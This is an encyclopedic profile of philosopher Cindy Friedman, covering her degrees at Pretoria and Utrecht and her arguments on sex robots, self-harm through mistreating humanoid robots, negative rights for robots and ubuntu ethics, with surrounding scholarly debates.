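# Cindy Friedman: career and work on the ethics of humanoid robots

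## Who is Cindy Friedman, and what did she study in South Africa?

Cindy Friedman is a philosopher who works on the ethics of humanoid robots, which are designed to look and behave like human beings. She wrote a master's dissertation on sex robots at the University of Pretoria in South Africa in 2020 and received her doctorate from Utrecht University in the Netherlands in 2025. She often writes about how treating humanoid robots as human affects the people who do so. In 2022 she applied ubuntu, a southern African tradition of ethics in which a person becomes fully human through relationships with other people, to robots that take the place of human company. She wrote that nobody had yet examined the subject from an African philosophical perspective. In 2023 she argued that people should grant humanoid robots negative rights, which are rights against interference such as violence, because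 this would keep human society from degrading morally.

### The terms of the debate

A social robot is designed to communicate and interact with people in ways they understand socially. It may respond to touch or hold a conversation, and it need not look like a person. In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm, Friedman and colleagues (2023) give the example of Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal whose responses some people find soothing. R2-D2 from *Star Wars* would count too. A humanoid robot also looks and behaves like a person. A sex robot, or "sexbot", is made for sexual use and is usually humanoid.

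To anthropomorphise is to attribute human characteristics to something non-human. People do this readily. Stone reports in *Living in the Age of the Automatic Sweetheart* (2022), a short survey of sex-robot ethics, that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which has no face or body, received over a million marriage proposals in 2017. Many of the proposals were presumably jokes, but if people respond this way to a loudspeaker, they can be expected to respond more strongly to a machine with a face and a human voice.

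The remaining terms come from moral philosophy. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or benefit in a way that matters morally for its own sake. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn baby is only a moral patient because others can wrong it but it cannot yet act wrongly. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. A car has no moral status, so someone who scratches it wrongs the owner, not the car.

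Philosophers disagree about whether a robot could ever be a moral patient, and Nyholm and colleagues trace the disagreement to two ways of settling the question. Some philosophers ask whether a robot has morally relevant properties, such as the capacity to suffer, or whether imitating or representing them is enough. Others look at how people relate to the robot. A robot that feels nothing would not qualify if it must actually have those properties, but it might qualify on the relational view if people live with it as a companion. Friedman often draws on the psychological fact that people can respond to something as a moral patient whether or not it is one, which makes it a "perceived moral patient". The concepts of moral agent and moral patient are both important in her 2020 conference paper, *Human-Robot Moral Relations*. She discussed the paper a year later on a podcast by ESDiT, the Dutch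 research programme her doctorate was part of.

### The Pretoria degree

Cindy Friedman studied philosophy at the University of Pretoria, where she wrote *The Ethics of Artificially Intelligent Sexbots* (2020), her dissertation for an MPhil (Master of Philosophy). The university, which put the dissertation online in January 2021, lists the degree as an MPhil, although its suggested citation has "MA Dissertation". Her contributor's note in *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (2022), a collection edited by Janina Loh and Wulf Loh, also lists a master's at Pretoria and research on the ethics of sexbots. Neither source gives an earlier degree, and a search for one found nothing, so where she did her undergraduate work is unknown.

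Her work in South Africa was therefore at master's level. She did her doctorate in the Netherlands at Utrecht University, which lists both the research and the graduation as its own.

Her supervisor at Pretoria was Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem. According to the International Academy for the Philosophy of Science, Ruttkamp-Bloem wrote her doctorate in mathematical logic and the philosophy of science, on the structure of scientific theories, and later turned to the ethics of AI, including machine ethics and social robots. She is best known for her work on policy. In 2020, Engineering News reported that she had been elected chair of a group of 24 specialists formulating the first global standard on the ethics of AI for UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. The group had started work that March, so the drafting overlapped with the year of Friedman's dissertation. It produced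 the draft of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Ruttkamp-Bloem has also headed Pretoria's philosophy department and led the AI ethics group at the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR), according to her biography in *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report on military AI from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague.

CAIR sponsored Friedman's dissertation, but the amount and form of its support are not on public record. The centre is a network with no single campus. According to the University of Pretoria, Tommie Meyer and Deshen Moodley founded it in November 2011 as a joint venture of the University of KwaZulu-Natal and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research body. Four more universities, including Pretoria, joined in 2015. The national science department provides most of the centre's funding.

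Another student there, Mabaso (2020), also worked on robot ethics. His Pretoria doctoral thesis, *Robots are not ethical like people*, proposed a framework for what he called functional ethics in everyday robots. Ruttkamp-Bloem supervised the thesis, and CAIR's co-founder Moodley co-supervised it. Friedman, working under Ruttkamp-Bloem in the same year, studied how people should behave towards robots rather than how robots should behave, which was Mabaso's concern.

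### How people use them, and what for

In Friedman's view, scholars had written a good deal about how sex robots might affect society but much less about how to respond, especially how to prevent harm. She proposes ethical conditions for interaction between people and sexbots, with the aim of keeping the technology "mainly beneficial to us as human interactants". Her approach is anthropocentric, or centred on human beings. The conditions are for the sake of the people involved and do not depend on any claim that the robot itself has interests.

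She then separates the question of what roles sexbots may fill in society from the question of how people behave towards them in those roles. She finds moral problems with both, but holds that ethics should concentrate on the second. She names no particular role, harm or condition in her abstract, so the best guide to what she had in mind is the surrounding debate.

The most developed proposal on roles comes from Karen Lancaster, whose chapter *Granny and the Sexbots* appeared in the same 2022 collection as Friedman's contributor's note. Lancaster argues, by ruling out the alternatives, that homes for the elderly could and should provide sexbots for residents who want them. Other residents would be the ideal partners, but British homes have about three women for every man (over four past the age of 85), and many residents are too frail for sex with another person. Asking nurses to have sex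 with residents would take away the nurses' control over their own bodies and give abusers an excuse. Hiring sex workers would raise legal and moral problems that a publicly funded home cannot take on. Sexual aids suit some residents, but others cannot or do not want to use them. Lancaster concedes that she knows of no home that provides sexbots, so evidence of how much they would help is scarce.

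In her 2023 review of Maurizio Balistreri's book *Sex Robots*, Friedman describes other roles for robots, as substitutes for sex workers, substitutes for the sexual assistants who care for people with disabilities, and romantic partners. The review came three years after her dissertation, but it is the fullest account in her own words of the harms that people in the field worry about. They ask whether sex with a robot shows that someone is comfortable with objectifying people, whether violence towards a robot would make a person more violent towards others, and whether affection for a machine is a kind of self-deception. Because makers give most sex robots a female appearance, they also worry that habits formed with the robots will affect how men treat women.

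Balistreri thinks these worries are understandable but unjustified. He considers a sex robot an elaborate sex toy, and he doesn't think using a toy objectifies a person. He also thinks that what people do in play, as in violent video games, need not carry over into real life. He answers the worry about self-deception by saying that people willingly let novels and films deceive them. He is more open on moral status. On the usual view, a robot that cannot suffer has no moral significance, but he thinks people's tendency to see robots as more than machines might be a reason to grant them some standing. Friedman found the book's optimism refreshing in a field where most well-known authors are worried, but thought experts would want deeper analysis. She did not say in the review which of Balistreri's answers she accepted.

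One passage in the review helps explain why someone might prefer to ask how people treat robots rather than what they use them for. Friedman notes that whether it would be good for robots to replace sex workers depends on what one already thinks of sex work. Someone who believes the trade harms women will welcome the robots, while someone who regards it as a respectable profession will see lost jobs. Arguments about the robots' role therefore tend to repeat an older argument that has little to do with robots. It is easier to distinguish between ways of treating a robot. Suppose two men own the same model for the same purpose, and one of them regularly acts out assaults on it. A judgement based on the robot's role has to treat the men alike, but most people would want to distinguish between them.

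### Is technology itself never good or bad?

Friedman bases her preference on the view that "it is never technology itself that is good, bad, or neutral"; how people use it makes it so. She concludes that people control how sexbots affect them morally.

Part of this claim is hard to deny. An unused robot has wronged nobody, and blaming the machine for what its owner does would excuse the owner. The claim also counters a simplistic argument for prohibition, that sexbots are bad just because of the kind of thing they are. Friedman's denial that technology is neutral is odder, because "technology is neutral" is the usual name for the view that value comes only from use. She may mean that a technology has no moral character of any sort before someone uses it, but in practice that is much the same view and is open to the same objection.

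The objection is that before anyone uses the robot, its designers have chosen its female body, its voice, and whether it can refuse. If the worry is that sexbots present women as things that are always available, then conditions on the owner's conduct don't address it, because a gentle owner has the same robot as a brutal one. Commercial pressure also affects these choices. In *Rebranding Sex Robots* (2025), Masterson studied the website, interviews and press releases of Realbotix, a company that moved from producing sex robots to developing social ones. She found that economic need influenced how the company presented its products, which in turn shaped the values in their design. None of this makes the robots good or bad in themselves, but it does mean that the decisions of designers and companies need examining as well as those of users.

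Roles can't be dismissed so easily either. Lancaster points out that equipment an institution provides generally has to meet a higher standard of necessity and safety than things people buy for themselves. A care home would have more to justify than a private buyer, even if a resident treated the same robot with the same consideration in both cases. That difference comes entirely from who supplies the robot and for what purpose.

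The phrase about moral fates is the weakest part, because it assumes that people control how they respond. Five years later, Friedman (2025) wrote in her Utrecht thesis, *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots*, that the human form of these machines makes it natural to relate to them as if they were human, far more so than with any other robot, and that this raises ethical concerns that other robots do not. If so, people following a rule about use must resist a response that the design encourages. Some will manage it, but it would be odd to make users wholly responsible and place no responsibility on the people who chose to give the robot a face.

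The best defence of the dissertation's claim about "how we use it" keeps only the human-centred part. A sexbot's shape matters morally because of how people respond to it, and in that sense the trouble lies with people and not in the silicone. A defender could instead reply that designing and selling are also things people do with technology, so that "how we use it" covers them, but then the claim would no longer direct ethics towards the user's conduct in particular. The 2025 thesis is consistent with the human-centred reading. Friedman still asks there what relating to humanoid robots does to people, but she wants the answers to inform decisions about the robots' "creation and deployment", and creation comes before use.

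## What did she do at Utrecht, with whom, and where is she now?

In August 2020, Utrecht University advertised a four-year doctoral post called "The Ethics of Humanoid Robots". Friedman's thesis has the same title and came out of the same research programme, and all three supervisors named in the advertisement supervised her. She was almost certainly hired for this post, although no public record directly connects her with the advertisement.

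### The post and the programme behind it

The post belonged to ESDiT, a national consortium rather than a Utrecht programme. Seven Dutch academic institutions run it from January 2020 to December 2029, on a combined budget of €27 million. The Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research funds it through Gravitation, a scheme for excellent research, and the institutions add matching funds.

ESDiT's researchers study technologies that unsettle people's concepts as well as their habits. The mechanical ventilator, for example, can keep a heart beating after the brain has stopped working, so doctors had to decide what they meant by "dead". The University of Twente, another member, says in its project description, *ESDIT*, that the programme aims for a comprehensive philosophical understanding of this century's socially disruptive technologies, especially of how they challenge such concepts.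 The robot post fell under "The Human Condition", one of the programme's four research lines. Utrecht was recruiting at the same time for a project on electoral technologies and democracy.

The advertisement described two trends. Engineers were building robots that look and act like people, such as companions for the elderly and the show robot Sophia, which Saudi Arabia had made an honorary citizen. Meanwhile, AI systems without human bodies were taking over human decisions, for example by advising doctors on whether to resuscitate coma patients. Utrecht expected the trends to converge in humanoid robots with humanlike AI, and wanted someone to work out what that would mean for the moral standing of human beings. Kant held that humanity is an end in itself, so people must never treat it merely as a means. One question was whether people should reassess what they think is ethically unique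 about being human if robots can look and act like humans too. Another was whom people should count as moral agents and moral patients.

In the finished thesis, Friedman instead asks how relating to humanoid robots as if they were human affects people and their interactions with the robots, and what this means for the technology's benefits and risks. She mentions neither Kant nor AI without a human body in her abstract.

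The change makes the project easier to defend. A Kantian could object to the advertisement that "humanity" in Kant's sense is the capacity to reason and set oneself goals, so a machine that only looks human leaves its value untouched. This objection doesn't apply to Friedman's version, because people may start to behave differently towards robots, or towards each other, even if the moral status of humanity stays the same. But her project now depends much more on how people actually respond to robots, which philosophy alone cannot establish.

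The emphasis of Friedman's project probably shifted during her doctorate. *Cindy Friedman*, a profile from her student years on the site of the Dutch research centre 4TU.Ethics and Technology, describes the project as being about how humanlike robots may lead people to question what it means to be human, particularly with regard to moral status. The final version is closer to her Pretoria dissertation, which was also about the human side of human-robot interaction.

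### The thesis

The thesis is dated 21 March 2025 and has 150 pages, according to Utrecht University. The 4TU centre published it as volume 39 of its Simon Stevin Series, which began in 2008 and had reached volume 44 by the end of 2025. The centre's list, *Publications in the Simon Stevin series*, includes other recent volumes on energy justice, health apps and solar climate engineering. Arthur Gwagwa, one of Friedman's co-authors, wrote volume 36, on African unity in a digital world.

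The thesis is a collection of papers, which Utrecht's catalogue entry doesn't list. Judging by date and subject, the most likely candidates are her 2022 article on ubuntu, her 2023 paper on rights for robots, and *Artefacts of Change*, an article on how humanoid robots may change society that came out a week after the thesis.

Friedman's papers share the premise that a robot's human form raises ethical concerns of its own. From this she concludes that society shouldn't rush to integrate humanoid robots before thoroughly examining those concerns. That conclusion leaves open whether anyone should build the robots at all.

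### Her supervisors

Ingrid Robeyns and Sven Nyholm supervised the project from beginning to end. Robeyns, a political philosopher, was the professor formally responsible for the doctorate. Nyholm works on the ethics of technology and published a book on humans and robots in 2020. The advertisement also listed a third supervisor, Peter-Paul Verbeek, then at Twente, who is known for arguing that technologies help shape people's moral decisions. That view is hard to reconcile with the claim in Friedman's master's dissertation that only the use of a technology makes it good or bad, though there is no record of what he and Friedman thought of the difference.

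Lily Frank joined them early on. *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, the programme's 2023 introductory book, lists her as an assistant professor at Eindhoven University of Technology who works on technologies of the body. By the time Friedman graduated, Verbeek had left the team and Lucie White had joined it. The reason for the change is not public.

Nyholm and Frank had already written about Friedman's subject. In 2017 they discussed whether a robot could consent to sex, and in 2019 they argued that sex robots may close some people off from relationships with other people, which matters because human relationships are more valuable. Nyholm went further in his 2020 book, arguing that people should avoid creating humanoid robots unless the robots bring a clear and morally significant benefit, for example in therapy. Friedman's call for caution is milder. She asks for the ethical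 work to come before the robots spread.

### Loving something that looks human

Friedman, Nyholm and Frank wrote the chapter *Emotional Embodiment in Humanoid Sex and Love Robots* for the 2022 collection *Social Robotics and the Good Life*. It opens with two people. Chuck, a Texan in the documentary *Hi, AI* (2019), tries to have a romantic relationship with a sex robot called Harmony, and in one scene the two sit down to an early morning coffee. Hanneke Wetzer, a Dutch artist, grew lonely during the Covid-19 lockdown of 2020 and bought a sex doll, Nadiah. She photographed their life together, including an evening on the sofa with a film and potato chips.

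Friedman, Nyholm and Frank use "emotional embodiment" to mean the connection between a humanlike body and intimate emotions. They argue that people associate the human form so closely with love and sexual attraction that they are likely to react more strongly to a humanoid robot or doll than to other machines. Wetzer's case fits this argument well because Nadiah is a doll and does nothing, so whatever closeness Wetzer felt owed a lot to the doll's shape. But two striking cases can't show how common such feelings are. People have also become attached to Replika, a chatbot app, so a body isn't necessary for these feelings. The more defensible claim is that a body strengthens a response that conversation alone can produce.

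The chapter covers three ethical questions and gives arguments for answering "yes" and "no" to each. The first is whether intimate emotions lose their value when their object looks human but feels nothing in return. Robert and Linda Sparrow (2006) would say that something essential is missing, because they think a relationship is meaningful only between beings capable of mutual affection and concern. Janina Loh (2019) sees treating a robot as a friend or romantic partner as a capability, not a shortcoming. Both views could be right about Chuck, whose affection may be real and express something good in him even though the relationship is one-sided.

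Another question is whether giving a human shape to an object made for one-sided sexual satisfaction expresses contempt for human beings, and in particular for the emotional capacities that normally go with that shape. Kathleen Richardson (2015) and Robert Sparrow (2017) think sex with such robots will almost inevitably represent morally objectionable ideas, including those of rape culture. Someone who sees a sex robot as an elaborate toy, as Balistreri does, would disagree.

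The paper's final example is a sophisticated robot that simulates distinctly human emotions, which raises the question of whether people ought to behave differently around it. John Danaher (2020) argues that a robot that consistently behaves like a being with moral status deserves moral consideration, whatever is happening inside it. Carissa Véliz (2021) disagrees, since on her account machines without consciousness or feelings are "moral zombies", neither agents nor patients. Danaher's supporters can point out that people also have only behaviour to go on with each other. His critics can answer that people also share a biology, and that a company can design a robot to display feelings because customers respond to them.

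Friedman and her co-authors don't choose between the answers. They wanted to give newcomers a "useful roadmap" and keep them from settling too soon on a simple view, so they present the arguments fairly neutrally, although they consider some stronger than others. This restraint was deliberate, given what Nyholm and Frank had argued in 2019. The chapter is therefore poor evidence of Friedman's own opinions, which are clearer in the papers she wrote alone.

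### A chapter by ten authors

Her other joint chapter from these years, *Social Robots and Society*, is broader in scope. It appeared in the 2023 ESDiT introduction, a book to which five Utrecht scholars contributed, according to Utrecht University. Nyholm led the chapter, and Friedman was one of nine contributing authors. She wrote the first draft of the part on social disruption and added material to the parts on concepts and future research. Five co-authors also worked on the social disruption part, so some of its arguments may not be hers.

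Much of that part is about what happens when robots enter roles that only people used to fill, such as friend or carer. Some robotics researchers want social robots to be capable of reciprocity, the give and take of human relationships, and cite experiments in which people enjoyed dealing with computer programs that returned favours. Aimee van Wynsberghe (2022) objects that a robot can't truly reciprocate. In her view, it imitates reciprocity so that people will accept it, so the relationship rests on deception.

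In the part she drafted, Friedman also raises the worry she calls crowding out, that relations with robots will replace relations with people. Researchers fear that elderly people might lose the human contact that reduces stress and helps prevent cognitive decline, and Danaher (2019) suggests that people with robot companions might go out into the world less and become passive recipients of what technology gives them. As evidence that crowding out is plausible, the chapter cites the case of Japanese men who lost interest in human partners because they could have a "virtual girlfriend" instead. This is weak support, because men might turn to a virtual girlfriend after they have already given up on dating.

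The part on concepts, which Nyholm drafted, takes up ESDiT's main theme, conceptual disruption. A technology is conceptually disruptive when people have no concept that fits it, or when conflicting concepts fit about equally well and they have to choose. For example, when Sony announced in 2014 that it would stop supporting older models of its robot dog AIBO, some owners took this to mean that their pets would die, and AIBO robots later received funerals in Japan. The owners knew that AIBO was a machine, but the word didn't seem to cover everything it had become for them.

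Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that people who respond to robots as living things are being deceived, and that this is wrong because people have a duty to see the world as it is. Others reply that nobody condemns parents for giving children cuddly toys, and that baby dolls can help people with dementia to recall a rewarding time of life. But the dementia example also supports the Sparrows, because someone who can't tell simulation from reality isn't playing make-believe. Danaher (2020) is not necessarily troubled by a robot that seems to have a capacity it lacks, such as affection, but he is seriously concerned about one that hides a capacity it has. A companion robot that secretly recorded conversations would be an example.

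It is also uncertain whether social robots can have moral status. Christopher Wareham (2021) draws on ubuntu to argue that they, like human beings, could become persons through other persons if people welcomed them into the moral community. Vincent Müller (2021) considers such views deeply misguided because, he argues, nobody can wrong a robot any more than a pencil or a toaster. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk (2020) suspect that the debate distracts from more urgent problems. In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm, Friedman and their co-authors treat the disagreement itself as a sign of disruption, since most technologies never make anyone wonder whether they are moral patients.

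The ten authors don't want to restrict research as far as Joanna Bryson (2010), who argued that people should build robots only as tools and never make any to which they would have obligations. They do call for care, and they suggest warning systems that tell people what each robot can do. Such warnings might stop a buyer from thinking that a robot understands more than it does. They would have done little for the AIBO owners, who knew what they had bought. People perceive social robots as in some sense alive even when they know better, as the authors observe, and a warning can correct a belief more easily than it can change that reaction.

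### Interviews, reviews and the years since

Friedman also presented her work on two podcasts. Nyholm interviewed her on the ESDiT episode in November 2021, and she talked about humanoid robots and ubuntu ethics on The Philosopher's Nest while still a doctoral candidate. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists two short pieces of hers in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. One is the review of Balistreri's *Sex Robots*. The other, "Robot Theology: Old Questions through New Media", appeared in the same volume and is probably a book review too, although the directory doesn't label it as one.

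It is unknown whether Friedman stayed at Utrecht, moved to another university or left academic work after March 2025, because no newer post appears in public sources. *Artefacts of Change*, published on 28 March 2025, still gives her affiliation as Utrecht's Department of Philosophy and Religious Studies, but authors often keep the address under which they did the research. Utrecht University described her as a PhD candidate in November 2025, and 4TU.Ethics and Technology described her as a PhD student in July 2026, although she already had the degree by then.

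## Why does she think mistreating a robot harms the person who does it?

Friedman's dissertation urged ethicists to look at how people treat sex robots. *Human-Robot Moral Relations*, a paper she published in December 2020 about social robots in general, gives a reason why that treatment could matter even if robots feel nothing. Much of the debate about social robots concerns whether a robot could be conscious, and so be a moral patient. She thinks this question often delays discussion of problems that people already have with robots, so she asks instead when the people themselves are moral patients.

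### Harming oneself through a robot

Friedman describes three ways people can be moral patients when they interact with robots. First, one person can use a robot to act on another, as when a jealous husband spies on his wife through a household robot's camera. The wife is the moral patient, and the robot is only the means he uses, like a telephone. Second, a robot's own actions can affect people. If a care robot drops a woman while lifting her out of bed, her injury matters morally even if nobody can agree on who is to blame. Third, people can be the moral patients of their own actions towards robots, which is the possibility that interests Friedman most.

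If a man keeps a humanoid robot at home and beats it most evenings while it cries out and puts up its arms, then on Friedman's account he is both the moral agent and the one who suffers the moral harm. The robot is "no more than" a perceived moral patient. She argues from two premises, that people perceive robots as conscious and that treating a robot immorally may morally harm the person who does it. She concludes that the moral relation between people and social robots is unique, because the same person is both its agent and its actual patient.

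Friedman seems to mean harm to a person's character, rather than physical injury or guilt, since she later wrote of damage to people's "moral fibre". The man gets used to ignoring the robot's cries, or learns to enjoy them. It matters that he perceives the robot as conscious, because he then has to suppress the feeling that it minds, which someone who kicks a broken toaster in anger doesn't have to do. He does this every evening, and it is plausible that the practice hardens him.

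Kant reasoned in much the same way about animals. He thought that people owe animals nothing directly, but that a man who is cruel to them becomes hard in his dealings with people too. *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (Darling, 2015) made an early case for protecting robots that nobody thinks are conscious. Friedman's contribution is to call the person who does the harm a moral patient, a term that others in the debate were tentatively applying to the robot.

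Her second premise looks circular at first. If the robot isn't really a moral patient, beating it must be immoral for some other reason. That reason can't be the harm to the person who beats it, because she derives the harm from the immorality. She could avoid the circle by calling a treatment immoral when it would wrong the robot if the robot were what it appears to be. Her argument requires only that a person can harm himself, which he certainly can. It doesn't require that he can wrong himself, which some philosophers would deny because he could always release himself from any duty he owed himself.

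Neither premise depends on whether the robot is conscious. The man hears it cry out and hits it again whether or not it feels pain, so nobody has to settle whether machines can be conscious before asking him to stop. If engineers one day built a robot that could suffer, he would still be harming himself, although the argument would leave out the main victim, the robot. But Friedman's statement that robots are no more than perceived patients would then be false. By making that statement, which her argument does not require, she takes a side in the debate she wanted to avoid.

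### From one man's character to a right for robots

The 2020 argument gives the man a reason to stop, but gives other people little reason to make him, since many people think that what an adult does to his own character is his own business. Friedman extended her argument to the rest of society in *Granting Negative Rights to Humanoid Robots*, a paper for the 2022 Robophilosophy conference, published in 2023.

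She argues there that society should grant humanoid robots negative rights, such as freedom from violence and discrimination. People relate to these robots in a humanlike way because the robots are so humanlike, so treating them immorally may damage people's own moral fibre and, collectively, that of society. Preventing the mistreatment therefore protects people from moral degradation. Friedman considers this a nuanced position in a debate that many scholars see in black and white. She is also more careful about the robots than she was in 2020, and says that people should grant the rights for the sake of human beings but "not necessarily only for the sake of robots".

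Rights of non-interference suit this argument. Mistreating a robot hardens the person who does it, so it is enough to require him to refrain. A positive right, for example to electricity or repairs, would oblige people to spend money on a machine, and it is hard to see whose character would benefit. But the distinction between the two kinds of right doesn't match the harm exactly. An owner who shuts a pleading companion robot in a cupboard and ignores it for weeks might become callous through neglect alone. And a right against all interference would stop owners from switching their robots off. Friedman's reasoning suggests that the right should cover only treatment that would coarsen the person who engages in it, so owners could presumably still turn their robots off at night.

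The argument is weakest where it moves from harm to the individual to harm to society. Perhaps many owners each become a little harsher, and the harm adds up. Or perhaps people, especially children, who see others abuse robots come to think it is normal. The risk of making abuse seem normal would justify a ban on beating robots in the street, but the man in the example does it at home. He harms society only if he goes on to treat his family or colleagues worse, so the case for a right that applies in his home depends on whether he does.

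Even then, the robot may not need a right. Rights usually protect whoever holds them, but this one would protect people rather than the robot. The law can forbid people to deface a war memorial without giving the memorial rights. Friedman could reply that companies also hold legal rights, largely for people's convenience. Still, a ban on cruelty to humanoid robots would protect people just as well and avoid an argument about what robots are.

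### Does cruelty to robots carry over to people?

There is reasonable evidence that people see robots as possible victims. Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, note that people deliberately abuse robots "with surprising frequency". They explain that in everyday interaction it makes sense to say that someone has harmed a robot, particularly one that shows distress, even though current robots are not moral patients because they feel no pain or fear and have no will to survive. Friedman makes the same distinction with her term "perceived moral patient". Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, found that people could readily imagine how robots, including those that look like animals or plain machines, might suffer at human hands.

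Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people videos of someone abusing either a human or a robot, in a study summarised by the Sentience Institute, which researches moral consideration for animals and AI. Viewers rated how acceptable, violent and abusive the act was, and how far the abuser meant to do harm. Their ratings did not differ significantly between human and robot victims, but viewers were less forgiving of a robot that fought back than of a human who did. The similar ratings support Friedman's first premise, at least for people who are watching, though the abuser may see the act differently.

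These studies don't show how people behave after they have been cruel to a robot. Finding that people who beat robots are also unkind to other people wouldn't be enough, because they may have been unkind to begin with. A better test would randomly assign people to treat a robot cruelly or kindly over some weeks, then compare how they treat others. It would also have to allow for the opposite result, that people who take out their anger on a robot are gentler with their families.

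Guingrich and Graziano (2024) have proposed how such an effect could come about. They argue that people who see an AI system as conscious draw on the mental habits they use with other people, so what they practise on the machine may carry over. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of what AI researchers and the public believe about machine experience, cites both Guingrich and Graziano's paper and Friedman's on rights. If the theory is right, it connects her two premises, because seeing the robot as conscious would allow the harm to spread. But the theory only explains how carry-over might work, and Friedman needs to know whether it happens and how strongly.

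Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms Do Not Support Social Robot Rights*, accepts that people react to social robots differently from other objects. But she finds little evidence that society suffers if it lets people harm robots, and she thinks legislation would hold back robots that could be useful in social care. Friedman claims only that mistreating robots may damage people. That possibility could justify advising owners or restricting what companies sell before there is proof, but a legal right that the state enforces against people in their own homes needs stronger evidence.

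### Critics of robot rights, and an ally

Like Friedman, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk start from human welfare, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They deny that robots can have rights, because robots are artefacts through which people act. In their view, the robot rights debate is a first-world concern that draws attention away from biased algorithms, exploited workers and lost privacy, which do most harm to the least privileged. They also want the people who design, sell and deploy machines to take responsibility for them. In the case of the beaten robot, they could ask why a company sold a machine that screams when its owner hits it. Selling one that doesn't scream, or doesn't look human, might prevent the harm more simply than a new right would.

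Friedman could answer that society can regulate both the company and the owner. A harder problem for her is that a right against interference might protect a robot's owner at other people's expense. If a humanoid robot patrols a shopping centre and films everyone who enters, for example, people may have good reason to block its way. She could avoid this problem by limiting the right to freedom from cruelty, which is all that her argument supports.

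Vincent Müller thinks that nobody can wrong a robot any more than a toaster. On what he calls the standard view, robots would have moral status if they had certain properties, above all sentience, and at present they don't. Friedman also held in 2020 that robots are not actual moral patients. Müller can object to her calling robots' protection a right, but his view doesn't contradict her claim that cruelty to a robot harms the person who commits it.

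Kamil Mamak's position is the closest to hers. In *Humanoid Robots Should Have More Rights than Robodogs* (2025), which he presented at David Gunkel's 2024 workshop on robot rights, he argues that mistreating humanoid robots could harm people indirectly and sometimes directly, for example if someone attacked a person they had mistaken for a robot. He concludes that humanoid robots should have more protection than other types of robot.

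Resemblance to humans doesn't by itself settle how much more protection humanoid robots deserve. Kant's argument was about animals, so a robot dog that whimpers when someone kicks it also seems a good candidate for protection. Banks's finding that people can imagine harm even to robots with no human features supports this. Mamak's claim is easier to defend because it is comparative. A robot dog may deserve some protection and a humanoid robot more, if people who abuse a human-shaped robot are more likely to carry the habit over to human beings. That condition needs evidence too. In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks asked 200 people which rights they would grant robots and why. The answers depended on the mental and emotional capacities that people believed robots had. A humanlike body may suggest such capacities, but a convincing voice may too.

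### Could a relationship give the robot moral status?

Friedman takes the way people respond to a robot as a fact about people, but the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think it can also bear on the robot's moral standing. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, Coeckelbergh (2010) argued that moral consideration differs between societies and changes over time, and that traditional moral theories neglect this because they look only for general criteria. He proposed starting from the relation between human and robot instead of treating each as a separate individual. Coeckelbergh (2013) added that this avoids having to find out which properties a machine really has. It also helps explain why someone can reason that a robot is only a machine and still flinch when another person hits it.

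Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, go further and hold that properties result from relations rather than precede them. For example, a family comes to credit its dog with a mind by living with it, rather than establishing that the dog has a mind before growing fond of it.

Suppose the violent man has a daughter who grew up with the robot and considers it a friend. On the relational view, the robot may have moral standing in that household, so he may wrong it by beating it. On Friedman's argument, he harms himself, and no doubt the daughter who has to watch, but not the robot. Both views make it hard to object to an owner who lives alone, regards his robot as scrap metal and feels nothing when he hits it. He has no relationship with the robot that could give it standing, and since he doesn't perceive a victim, he may not be hardening himself either.

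Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, doubts that the relational view gets beyond human-centred ethics, as its supporters hope it does, because which robots count morally still depends on human perceptions and values. If he is right, the relational view is closer to Friedman's than it looks, and she is more open about putting people first.

De Ruiter (2025) raises a more serious objection in *Dangerous liaisons*. She argues that people are often mistaken in how they relate morally to others, and that social AI makes this worse because its makers design it to evoke moral responses. We therefore need something other than the relationship to tell us when moral status is real. This objection doesn't apply to Friedman, because she doesn't infer a robot's moral status from people's feelings about it. But her proposal has a similar weakness.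 If robots get legal protection because they seem human, a manufacturer can get that protection for a product by giving it a face and making it scream.

*On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) rejects the relational view and defends one based on properties such as rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. A company can't give a robot these properties just by changing its appearance. But they are odd properties to look for in a robot that someone is beating, since most people would first want to know whether it can feel pain.

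Nyholm and Friedman have written a paper that weighs both properties and relations. Friedman cited it as forthcoming in *Artefacts of Change* in March 2025, but it is unclear whether it has been published. Nyholm is now a professor at LMU Munich, and in November 2026 the paper was not listed on *Research Group Sven Nyholm*, a page from the Munich machine-learning centre MCML that includes only some of the group's publications. Anyone who combines the two approaches has to decide which one prevails when they conflict, as they do when a family loves a robot that feels nothing.

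## What does she think humanoid robots may do to human relationships?

Friedman thinks that even a man who is kind to his robot may lose something if he gives it time he would otherwise have given to people. He doesn't harden himself, as she fears a man who beats a robot might, but he may have less of a relationship with other people. In *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, Friedman (2022) uses ubuntu to explain what he would lose.

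### Becoming fully human

"Ubuntu" is a Zulu word with no exact English equivalent. It often appears with the saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, roughly "a person is a person through other persons". Some scholars use the word for a worldview of precolonial African societies, and it also became a political idea during the struggles for liberation in Zimbabwe and South Africa. Friedman uses it for an ideal of character. On this view, everyone is born biologically human but becomes "fully human" only by growing morally. She compares it to the Yiddish word *Mensch*, which means a human being but is used to praise a good person.

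People become fully human only by showing concern for others within relationships of mutual dependence, which Friedman, following the philosopher Mogobe Ramose, calls humane relations. Martin Prozesky lists ten traits of ubuntu, including gentleness, hospitality and generosity. Friedman instead uses equality, reciprocity and solidarity, which she takes from Dorothea Gädeke. Gädeke doesn't define them individually, and Friedman says she chose them partly because they are easy to apply to robots.

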